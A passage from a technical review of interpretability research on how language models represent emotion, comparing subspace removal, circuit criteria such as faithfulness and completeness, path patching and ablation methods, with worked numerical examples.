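| Apertus 8B | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 | Second half of 32 layers |
| Gemma 4 E4B | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 | Strongest by layer 16 of 42 |

The last two rows show the best result from any layer, which makes those models look somewhat better than they should. Valence replicates well, but arousal does not. Van der Ben and colleagues found arousal correlations above 0.21 only with stories Gemma wrote. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated either, because the correlation held only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included.

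In Gemma 2 27B, the arrangement of the emotions changed sharply between layers 22 and 26 of 46, then stayed almost constant through layer 34. But much of it was already present in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream. The correlation with valence was 0.48 in the embeddings, before any head or neuron had acted. Part of the valence geometry therefore comes from the embeddings, and no list of heads and neurons could account for that part. Arousal depends more on later processing, since its correlation rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31.

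The two smaller models differ more. In Apertus, the correlation with valence is near zero through the first half of the model and passes 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation peaks early and, with the Apertus stories, falls almost to zero by layer 18. Gemma may still represent valence at that point, because the measure uses only the axis of greatest variation, and valence can drop out of that axis if the emotions begin to differ more in some other way. The overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed at that depth.

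A result from Apertus is harder to reconcile with one stable direction. Valence directions derived from the model's own stories never had a cosine similarity above 0.49 in absolute value between any two layers. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that this may be noise, and they used only nine stories per emotion. By contrast, Chenxi Wang and colleagues found similarities above 0.90 among the later layers of Llama. If the direction does change with depth, some components must be causing the change.

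Neither replication included steering, so they support the findings about geometry but not those about behaviour.

### Removing the subspace

If a model relies on an emotion subspace, removing it should do more damage than removing another subspace of the same size. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested this in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each of eight emotions from 7,417 Reddit comments by subtracting the average of the other seven emotions. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span only seven dimensions. The models classified tweets and sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. This task is coarser than naming an emotion, so the results apply to emotion recognition only indirectly.

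The intervention removes a fraction $\beta$ of the part of the activation that lies in the subspace:

$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are seven perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Setting $\beta = 1$ completely removes the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. Doing this in one middle layer lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points in both models, while removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered it by less than a point.

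That comparison is unfair because the two kinds of subspace remove different amounts of the activation. Most of an activation's energy (its squared length) lies in a few directions, so a random subspace usually captures very little of it. A subspace computed from real text captures more. In the larger model, removing the emotion subspace took away 8.10% of the activation's energy, compared with 0.35% for a random one. Removing 23 times as much energy might harm the model regardless of what the subspace represents.

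Khan and colleagues therefore chose $\beta$ separately for each text, so that both removals changed the activations by the same energy. Energy grows with $\beta^2$, so the average figures for the larger model imply a $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{0.35/8.10} \approx 0.21$. The matched test thus measures whether removing only about a fifth of the emotion component does more harm than an equally large random change. The table gives percentage accuracy on 600 tweets.

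| | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.17 | 87.50 |
| Full removal of the emotion subspace | 77.83 | 77.83 |
| Removal of a random subspace (average of 50) | 86.39 | 87.04 |
| Removal of the emotion subspace at matched energy | 84.00 | 85.94 |
| Excess loss at matched energy, in points | 2.39 | 1.10 |

The excess loss was about 14 tweets in the smaller model and 7 in the larger. Both results are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but stricter confidence intervals exclude zero only for the smaller model. The researchers had inspected these tweets in earlier experiments, so they call the analysis exploratory. On film reviews, the excess losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction.

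Even the effect on tweets may not be specific to emotion. The subspace contains 57% to 59% of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, so removing the subspace also removes much of the general sentiment direction. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established "a uniquely emotional mechanism". A stricter control would remove directions that vary just as much in real text but reflect topic or style.

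With the subspace fully removed, both models still classified 78% of the tweets correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They must have used other information, either from other directions or from the text, which later layers could have used to recover it. So neither the subspace nor a short list of neurons fully accounts for the behaviour.

### One direction, many possible writers

All these results are compatible with emotion circuits. A circuit consists of the components that write a direction and those that respond to it, so even if the model represents emotion as a direction, a small set of components may still write most of it. Researchers have found particular heads that carry the simpler direction separating positive from negative sentiment. Van der Ben and colleagues warn that models with similar valence correlations can differ in where and how they compute valence. Chenxi Wang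 and colleagues started from emotion directions and then looked for the components behind them.

As an invented example, let $v$ be an anger direction of length 1, and suppose that 200 components write to the stream before a certain layer. On an angry text, they together raise the anger score by 8.0 above its average over many texts. In model P, two heads write $4v$ each and the other components add nothing, while in model Q, all 200 components write $0.04v$ each. The stream gains $8v$ in both models.

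If the later layers are the same, no experiment on the residual stream at that layer can distinguish P from Q. Probing, steering and removing the subspace all give the same results in both.

To tell them apart, a researcher has to split the score into each component's contribution, as in the earlier worked example, counting only what the component adds beyond its average output. Sorting the contributions from largest to smallest shows how quickly they add up to the total. The researcher can then check the ranking by mean-ablating the top components. The table adds a model M, in which two components contribute 2.0 each and the other 198 share the remaining 4.0 equally.

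| | Model P | Model Q | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contribution to the anger score | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Score lost without the top 2 components | 8.0 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| Score lost without the top 20 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Average score lost without 20 random components | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effective number of writers | 2 | 200 | 7.9 |

The last row condenses the ranking into one number. If $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$, the effective number of writers is

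$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

This works when all the contributions are positive. Components that push against anger need a separate count.

The average loss from random removal is the same in all three models, so we have to look at individual draws to see how concentrated the writing is. In model P, about four out of five random sets of 20 contain neither of the two heads, and removing one of these sets causes no loss, while in model Q removing any set of 20 causes a loss of exactly 0.8.

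Neither Reichman and colleagues nor Sofroniew and colleagues report such a breakdown, so their results don't favour Q over P. The closest evidence is Chenxi Wang and colleagues' ablation curves. Llama's curve levels off after the first few neurons per layer, as it would in P. Qwen's keeps falling, which looks more like M, with a few large writers and a long tail of small ones.

The count also depends on which step of the computation one examines. The two heads in P might be copying an anger signal that 200 neurons had built up at earlier tokens, in which case two components write the signal at the last step and 200 write it at the step before. Counting the components that read the direction takes a different experiment, in which a researcher would remove the direction from the input of one later component at a time, leave the residual stream intact for the others, and measure how much the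 model's answer changes.

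## What makes a localized set a circuit

Researchers can identify the components that write an anger direction and those that respond to it without knowing which components in the first group affect which in the second. They disagree about whether they must find those connections before calling the components a circuit.

### Two uses of the word

In the stricter sense of the term, a circuit is a subgraph of the model that accounts for a particular behaviour. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one becomes part of the input of the other. Hanna and Mueller (2024) explain in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that an edge commits a researcher to the claim that the later node's activation depends heavily on the earlier node's.

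In the looser sense, a circuit is any set of components that jointly influence a behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe how the word first meant connections between features, then connections between heads and MLPs, and is now applied by some researchers to the general flow of information through a model. Chenxi Wang and colleagues use "circuit" for components that they ranked one at a time. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, respond to a recent complaint that the word combines the separate ideas of sparsity, localizability and modularity.

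Someone who reads that a model has an anger circuit will expect to learn how the model gets from the text to an angry reply. Showing that the components form a subgraph doesn't explain this. The residual stream links every component to every later one, so any set of heads and neurons is formally a subgraph, even a random set, and a link means only that information could pass between two components.

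### The parts of the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set the standard that most later work refers to. The researchers studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56. The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time.

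They explain this behaviour with 26 heads, each with a specified position, target and role:

| Type of head | Number | Acts at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The token after the first "John" | The first "John" | Copies information about "John" one place forward |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
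| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Produces the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last token | The second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
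| Backup name mover | 8 | The last token | Varies | Helps to replace the name movers if someone removes them |

These roles can be tested. For example, if the name movers' role is to copy the name they attend to, they should do so for any name. The researchers computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

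They also found that the S-inhibition heads signal both which name is repeated and where it first occurred, and that the position matters more. Patching in outputs with both signals reversed changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

The account covers only attention heads. The researchers left all the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. As with emotion circuits, the circuit's sparsity also depends on what total it is measured against. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but Kevin Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position.

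### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. To compute $F(C)$, the researchers mean-ablate every head in $M$ outside $C$, replacing its output with its average over sentences that have the same structure but three different names. The ablated heads therefore still carry information about the sentence's grammar, but not about which name is repeated.

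Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the full model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

For the 26 heads this gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference.

Completeness requires the two to stay close when the same components $K$ are removed from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

The backup heads show why this is necessary. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it looks better than the full 26-head circuit. But removing whole groups of heads damaged the simpler circuit much more than the model, which shows that it lacks components the model can use.

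Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least one situation:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

A backup head can satisfy this even if removing it alone does nothing, because $K$ can include the name movers. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, since some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

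Completeness is much harder to establish. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets $K$, so the researchers could test only a sample. Random sets and whole types of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this carefully studied circuit is incomplete.

Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons take over when emotion neurons are masked, which would mean the masked set is incomplete. If they are right, a researcher should be able to find the replacements, add them to the set, and show that removing both groups lowers accuracy.

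### Faithfulness scores above 1

To compare circuits across tasks, researchers often rescale faithfulness so that 0 means no better than a fully ablated model and 1 means equal to the full model. If $m$ is the score for the behaviour and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, then

$$\text{normalized faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the score is the logit of "anger" minus the logit of "sadness". The score is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 3.3 with only the circuit left. The normalized faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.80$. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0 would give 0.825, but that counts the 0.5 that remains with everything ablated as part of the circuit's contribution.

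A normalized faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit behaves differently from the model. If a circuit omits a head that normally suppresses "anger", its raw score might rise to 5.0, for a normalized faithfulness of 1.29. Errors can also cancel, so a circuit that leaves out one head contributing +1.0 and another contributing −1.0 could still have a normalized faithfulness of exactly 1.

Hanna and Mueller report a faithfulness of 3.48 for a set of 65 SAE features in Pythia-70m, a very small model. They selected the features by their estimated effects while studying how the model reads ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma should come next if the politician signed the bill, and "was" if the bill begins a new clause. The set includes features that favour each reading, but they think the score is so high because they missed many that favour the comma. When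 they lowered the threshold for including features, faithfulness moved unevenly towards 1, but it took many hundreds of features to get close. For another type of sentence, 155 features reached a faithfulness of only 0.20.

The formula may also have contributed to the high value. Hanna and Mueller average the ratio over sentences. If the full model barely differs from the ablated one on a few sentences, their denominators are close to zero and they can dominate the average.

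### Testing and estimating connections

None of these criteria tests a particular connection, because they all add or remove whole components. To test connections, Kevin Wang and colleagues developed path patching. Suppose we want to know whether head A affects the answer through head B:

1. Run the model on an original text and on an altered one, and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the original text again with A's output from the altered text. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLPs respond, and record the input that B would receive.
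3. Run it on the original text once more, changing only B's input to the recorded one. Let everything after B respond normally.

In path patching from head A to head B, the change in the final score is the part of A's effect that reaches the answer through B without passing through other heads on the way. If ordinary patching of A lowers an anger score by 2.0 and path patching from A to B lowers it by 1.5, most of A's effect probably goes through B. If path patching doesn't change the score, the direct connection between A and B isn't important, though both heads might be.

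Researchers can also restrict the test to B's queries, keys or values. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, finding first the name movers and then the heads that affect the name movers' queries. When they patched this path for all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This result supports the claim that the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend by affecting the name movers' queries.

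Path patching is slow because it tests one connection at a time. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and Llama-3.2-3B, Chenxi Wang and colleagues' main model, has 217,728. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections together. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the score $m$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{x_v} m$$

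Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered texts, and $\nabla_{x_v} m$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of $v$. If the altered text changes $u$'s output by $(-1.5, 0.5)$ and the gradient is $(0.8, 0.2)$, the estimate is $-1.2 + 0.1 = -1.1$. A few passes through the model produce the outputs and gradients needed to compute the estimate for every edge.

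Like other gradient estimates, this one is unreliable for large changes. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Researchers still need to check the selected edges by actually patching them.

### A circuit for animacy

Most well-known circuits perform tasks with a clear rule, which emotion lacks. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied the refined estimate to animacy, which is closer to emotion in this respect. A person naturally follows "The bridge was inspected by the", while a thing or an event naturally follows "The bridge was flooded by the". They compared the average logits of about 400 to 450 nouns for people with those of a similar number of inanimate nouns. They then looked for the smallest set of edges that restored 85% of the difference between the two sentences.

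The circuit needed 1.74% of the edges in Qwen3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Random sets of the same number of edges restored almost nothing. Punzo and colleagues describe these circuits as larger and more distributed than those for several simpler tasks. Most of the important components were MLPs, from the first layer to the late layers.

Within each circuit, a much smaller set of edges was necessary. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model. None of the other tested sets of 20 came close, and the most damaging of them in Qwen left faithfulness at 0.58. However, the connection from the input to the first MLP was among the highest-ranked edges. The two sentences differ only in the verb, so corrupting that connection gives the first MLP the wrong verb, which could also harm tasks unrelated to animacy.

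The circuits also depended on the task used to find them. They often kept working when the researchers changed only the sentences or only the possible answers, but not when they changed both. With both changed, the full models still chose correctly 84% to 94% of the time, while the circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time. Punzo and colleagues therefore call their results "task-relative causal subgraphs" rather than the circuit for animacy. They also say they don't know which features the core represents or exactly how the model transforms them. An emotion circuit found with a single prompt template might be just as narrow.

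### How six circuits fared in stricter tests

A faithfulness of 85% or 87% sounds high, but there is no natural threshold for a good score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced thresholds with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
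- **Independence:** after someone removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two were in models that other researchers had built to run known programs, so the true circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One of these is the indirect-object circuit. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Durs" when "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

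| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits show that a circuit can pass, but the equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that reached 95% of the model's score on every example would score below the model in every comparison and fail. The equivalence and independence tests also pass a circuit when there is no evidence against it, so a test with too little data could pass a flawed circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

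On their more flexible tests, the circuits that failed did better. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, both included unnecessary edges, since removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's made little difference to their faithfulness.

### A nine-head circuit for sentiment

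The closest thing to an emotion circuit with tested connections concerns sentiment in GPT-2 small. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should continue with a word such as "great", or with "terrible" if the adjective and verb are negative. They found nine attention heads by using path patching and analyzing what each head attends to. In the table, 7.1 means head 1 of layer 7, counting from zero.

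| Role | Heads | Write to | Read from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sentiment | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | The second "movie" | The adjective and the verb |
| Read the summary | 8.5, 9.2, 9.10 | The last token | The second "movie" (9.2 also reads the adjective and verb) |
| Read the sentiment directly | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | The last token | The adjective and the verb |

The word "movie" is neutral, but the second "movie" token in the prompt comes to hold information about whether the review was positive. Tigges and colleagues tested whether this information affects the answer by patching heads 7.1 and 7.5 only along their paths through 8.5 and 9.2. This shifted the logit difference between positive and negative answers by 7% and 4%. The information therefore affects the answer, but these two paths carry only a small part of the effect.

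They then patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb, using activations from a review with the opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's preference in 97% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the part of the activations that lies along the sentiment direction reversed the preference in 58.3% of cases and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. So the circuit depends heavily on a single direction, which supports the earlier point that a direction and a small set of heads can be two parts of the same mechanism.

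Summaries mattered more in a harder task. In the prompts, one person loves parties and another hates them, and a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, predicts how one of them would feel about an invitation. Patching the phrases about parties but not the commas after them lowered the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas lowered it by 37%. Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction from real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Removing it at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy by 18 points. Tak and colleagues' last-token patching could have missed information stored at intermediate tokens like these commas.

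The nine heads are better understood than any emotion circuit so far, but the evidence has gaps. The patching experiments changed the heads inside an otherwise intact model, so they don't show how well the heads would perform with everything else ablated. The researchers also paid little attention to the MLPs. In this task, the adjective already carries the sentiment, so the circuit mostly has to move it to the end of the prompt. To recognize fear in "A housemate came at me with a knife", a model must also infer the emotion from the situation.

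### Circuits with many small contributors

A good explanation does not always come down to a few important heads, although the indirect-object and sentiment circuits might suggest that it does. The in-context learning study by Gao and Gao is a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-4B and two other models lists of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They scored the answer by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats, so a score of 1 means the model gives the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one.

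In Qwen, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. Another 24 "brake" heads work against whichever label came last.

No single head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, while switching the new sentence to the other class changes the answer by 1.3 nats. Fourteen heads account for half of the direct change, and 46 account for 80% of it. Removing any one head causes a drop of at most 0.14 nats. Removing twenty readers together causes a drop of 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers causes none. Ranking heads individually and keeping only those with a large effect could therefore miss almost all of this mechanism.

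Gao and Gao also tested the connections. They switched the class of one sentence in the list and patched the twenty readers' outputs from the changed prompt into the original one. This transferred about 60% of the effect on the answer. When they also held the inputs of later components at their original values, they found that roughly a third of the readers' effect reaches the logits directly and the rest passes through later heads and MLPs.

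Faithfulness was measured by keeping the named heads and replacing the outputs of all the others at the final position. An initial set of 79 heads, 7% of the total, preserved about 60% of the model's preference for the right label, while random sets did about as badly as keeping no heads. Preserving the full preference took 189 heads, or 16%.

With those 189 heads, however, the circuit did better than the full model, because many of the excluded heads suppress the right answer. Gao and Gao's figures imply a normalized faithfulness of about 2.3. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It does seem to contain enough heads to produce the right answer, but it isn't complete by Kevin Wang and colleagues' definition, which would also require the heads that suppress that answer.

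The many readers aren't just weak copies of each other. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 and multiplied the output of the other three by four, the answer recovered only partly, and multiplying by eight made the result worse. An emotion mechanism could have the same form. In that case, the best explanation would describe what a large group of heads reads and writes, since a list of the top ten would leave most of the computation unexplained.

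### Four claims of increasing strength

Researchers who report an emotion circuit may be making any of four claims, which require different evidence:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated set | The components' activations differ when the emotion is involved | Differences that hold up on new texts |
| Causal set | Changing the components changes the emotion behaviour | A larger effect than changing comparable components |
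| Sufficient subgraph | The components and their connections produce most of the behaviour on their own | Normalized faithfulness near 1 on new texts with everything else ablated, and far above that of random subgraphs |
| Explained circuit | Researchers know what each component or group reads, computes and passes on | Tests of the connections and roles, and correct predictions about new cases |

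A causal set, which earlier sections called a localized set, can be far from sufficient. For example, removing the heads that carry the word "funeral" to the end of a prompt might stop a model from recognizing sadness, but those heads couldn't recognize it alone. A sufficient subgraph can also remain largely unexplained, as the animacy circuits do. To support either claim, a researcher should also report how complete and minimal the set is.

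Predicting new cases is a good test of an explanation because the researcher can't have fitted the explanation to them. If GPT-2 small finds the right name (Mary) by detecting that the other name (John) is repeated, then repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Kevin Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. A comparable test for an anger circuit would use the proposed mechanism to predict which texts the model will misread, then check those predictions.

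## What ablation, amplification and random controls show

Chenxi Wang and colleagues conclude that their top-ranked neurons and heads are "not only necessary but also sufficient" for emotional expression. Their ablation and amplification results support a narrower claim, partly because of how they measured the effects.

### A score that has to fall

Zeroing a top-ranked neuron necessarily lowers the projection score in its own layer, because Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons with the same direction they used to compute the score.

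How later layers respond isn't fixed in advance, but the residual stream also carries the loss forward. If zeroing a neuron in layer 10 lowers the score there by 1.0 and nothing else reacts, the score also falls by about 1.0 in every later layer with a similar emotion direction. The researchers add up the scores of all 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, so zeroing that neuron can lower the total by up to 18. Zeroing a neuron in layer 25 with the same effect on its own layer's score can lower the total by only 3.

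The comparison with random neurons doesn't solve the problem. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. A random neuron therefore pushes only weakly along the anger direction, and is equally likely to push against it. Zeroing a handful of random neurons will barely change the projection score, even if those neurons affect the model's emotional tone.

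Suppose the experiment used a meaningless direction, and the contributions of a layer's 8,192 neurons to it were normally distributed around zero. The top four neurons would together contribute about 14 standard deviations, while four random ones would contribute zero on average. The graph would still show a steep drop for the chosen neurons and a flat line for the random ones.

The shape of the curve is better evidence. In this imaginary case, the top 128 neurons would contribute about 23 times as much as the top four. Llama's curve levels off well before that, and in Qwen the drop for 128 neurons per layer was only 2.4 to 4.2 times the drop for four. The push along the emotion directions is therefore more concentrated than ranking alone would produce. But real activations are less even than a normal distribution, and a few neurons with very large outputs might dominate almost any direction.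 Repeating the ablation along random directions in the same models would show how much of the concentration is specific to emotion.

Wang and colleagues measured the drop on new texts, which rules out a ranking that merely fits chance features of the first 480 events. But the neurons and the directions stay the same, so most of the arithmetic still applies. Their text results answer the objection much better, because the judge rated replies without any information about the emotion directions. It found the intended tone in 99.65% of Llama's replies after amplification.

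That experiment tests whether the anger neurons are sufficient, but the paper doesn't test whether they are necessary by removing them and instructing the model to "Always reply in anger". Text may change much less than an internal score does, as Du and colleagues found for pitch in synthetic speech. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) removed emotion directions from the last layer of eight models. Even when the intervention was strong enough to remove 60% of an emotion's words, the judged emotion fell by only 19 points.

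### What zeroing does to the model

Zeroing a neuron also removes what it contributes regardless of the emotion. For example, of the two invented neurons from the ranking example, D has an activation of 3.0 in angry runs and averages 2.95 over all six emotions, while E has an activation of 1.5 in angry runs and averages 0.5 over all six.

| | Neuron D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the anger direction | 0.5 | 0.8 |
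| Drop in anger score after zeroing | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Drop after substituting the average over six emotions | 0.025 | 0.8 |

Zeroing makes D look more important than E, while substituting the average shows that D contributes almost nothing specific to anger.

The Qwen results suggest that the real list contains many neurons like D. Zeroing the top 512 neurons in each layer lowered the emotion score by 740 to 839 points. Amplifying the same neurons, which adds only the difference between one emotion and the average of all six, raised it by 226 to 344 points. If the later layers responded in proportion, substituting the average would remove that difference, so only 31% to 41% of the drop from zeroing would be specific to the emotion. This estimate is rough because the amplification runs had no emotion instruction.

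Zeroing one component can also disrupt others. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that all components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can push later, relevant ones into states they don't normally enter. In its experiments, circuits extracted with zero ablation needed more components than those extracted with mean ablation to keep the same performance.

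When the nine top-ranked attention heads in every layer of Qwen were zeroed, the drop in score was 63 to 78 points smaller than when only eight were zeroed, and this held for all six emotions. Unless many of the ninth-ranked heads suppress the emotion, other parts of the model must have responded to the loss of these heads.

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results, but not in every model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them on grammar tasks in seven models. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, including Llama, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, average activations were close to zero, so the two methods did almost the same thing, whereas GPT-2's averages were often further from zero. The choice of method matters most for neurons with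 large average activations, which Wang and colleagues' ranking favours. Repeating their experiment with mean ablation would be a simple check, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this for its own main experiments.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) goes further by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, found by training. No other method that removes the output's dependence on the input can do less damage on average, so any remaining damage can't come from a badly chosen constant. A study of emotions would need to choose one constant for all six together. If it chose one for angry replies alone, the least damaging constant might always push towards anger, and the neuron would appear unnecessary.

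Zeroing random neurons hardly changed Llama's score, which gives Wang and colleagues some evidence that zeroing isn't destructive in itself. But a typical random neuron may already be nearly inactive, in which case zeroing it barely changes the model's state.

### When one head can stand in for another

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this with three kinds of logic gate. They built a toy model with two attention heads whose outputs add up to $x$, followed by a function that turns $x$ into the final output. For an OR gate, the function is

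$$m(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$$

Suppose both heads detect anger and each writes 1, so $x = 2$. An OR gate then outputs 1. With one head removed, $x = 1$ and the output is still 1; it falls to 0 only when both are removed. An AND gate outputs $\max(0, x-1)$, so it needs both heads. An ADDER gate outputs the sum, and in the toy model its second head writes 1.5 instead of 1.

| Working heads | OR | AND | ADDER |
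|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one head at a time from the intact model reveals both heads of the AND gate and neither head of the OR gate. Disabling both heads and restoring one at a time gives the opposite result. Both methods reveal the ADDER gate's heads.

One common automated search permanently deletes any component whose removal makes no difference, then tests the next. In the OR gate, it deletes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends on the testing order. Gradient estimates on the intact model miss both heads because the OR function is flat at $x = 2$.

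Chen and colleagues combined removal and restoration to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. At the same number of edges, removing these circuits did more damage than removing circuits found by ablation alone, so the combined search had found more of the backups. Circuits from the two methods worked about equally well in isolation. In the indirect-object task, the edges of an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions.

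A mechanism can also be spread over several components, none of which is a backup for another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied how a model keeps track of a position in two eight-element algebraic structures. In one, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the measured effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, but cutting four connections together removed 68.7%.

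Redundancy could therefore explain why Lee and colleagues saw no drop for some emotions. But if masking those emotions' neurons together with the suspected replacements also causes no drop, redundancy between the two groups isn't the explanation.

Wang and colleagues' head ranking avoids this problem because it measures what a head writes before the rest of the model responds. In the toy OR gate, each head would get a score of 1, even though removing either one alone changes nothing downstream. Their list can therefore include backups that a search based on the final output would miss. But neither head in an OR gate is necessary on its own, so zeroing many components at once can show at most that the group is necessary.

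### Inducing an emotion and producing one normally

Adding the words "Always reply in anger" to the prompt is enough to make Llama write angry replies, but those words only trigger the model's anger mechanism. Amplifying 560 components might also only trigger it, because the rest of the model, including more than 228,000 other neurons, can still turn the added signal into angry sentences.

Three experiments that sound alike therefore test different things:

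| Experiment | Prompt | Selected components | Rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Asks for anger | Zero or average output | Runs normally |
| Amplification | Doesn't mention emotion | Normal output plus an anger signal | Runs normally |
| Circuit alone | Asks for anger | Run normally | Average output |

Only the last test checks whether the selected components are sufficient on their own. Kevin Wang and colleagues used it to test the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit, but Chenxi Wang and colleagues did not run it. It would be hard to pass, since a model with almost all its neurons fixed at their averages may not be able to write a sentence. A fairer version would measure something smaller, such as how much more likely the model makes an angry next word than a calm one.

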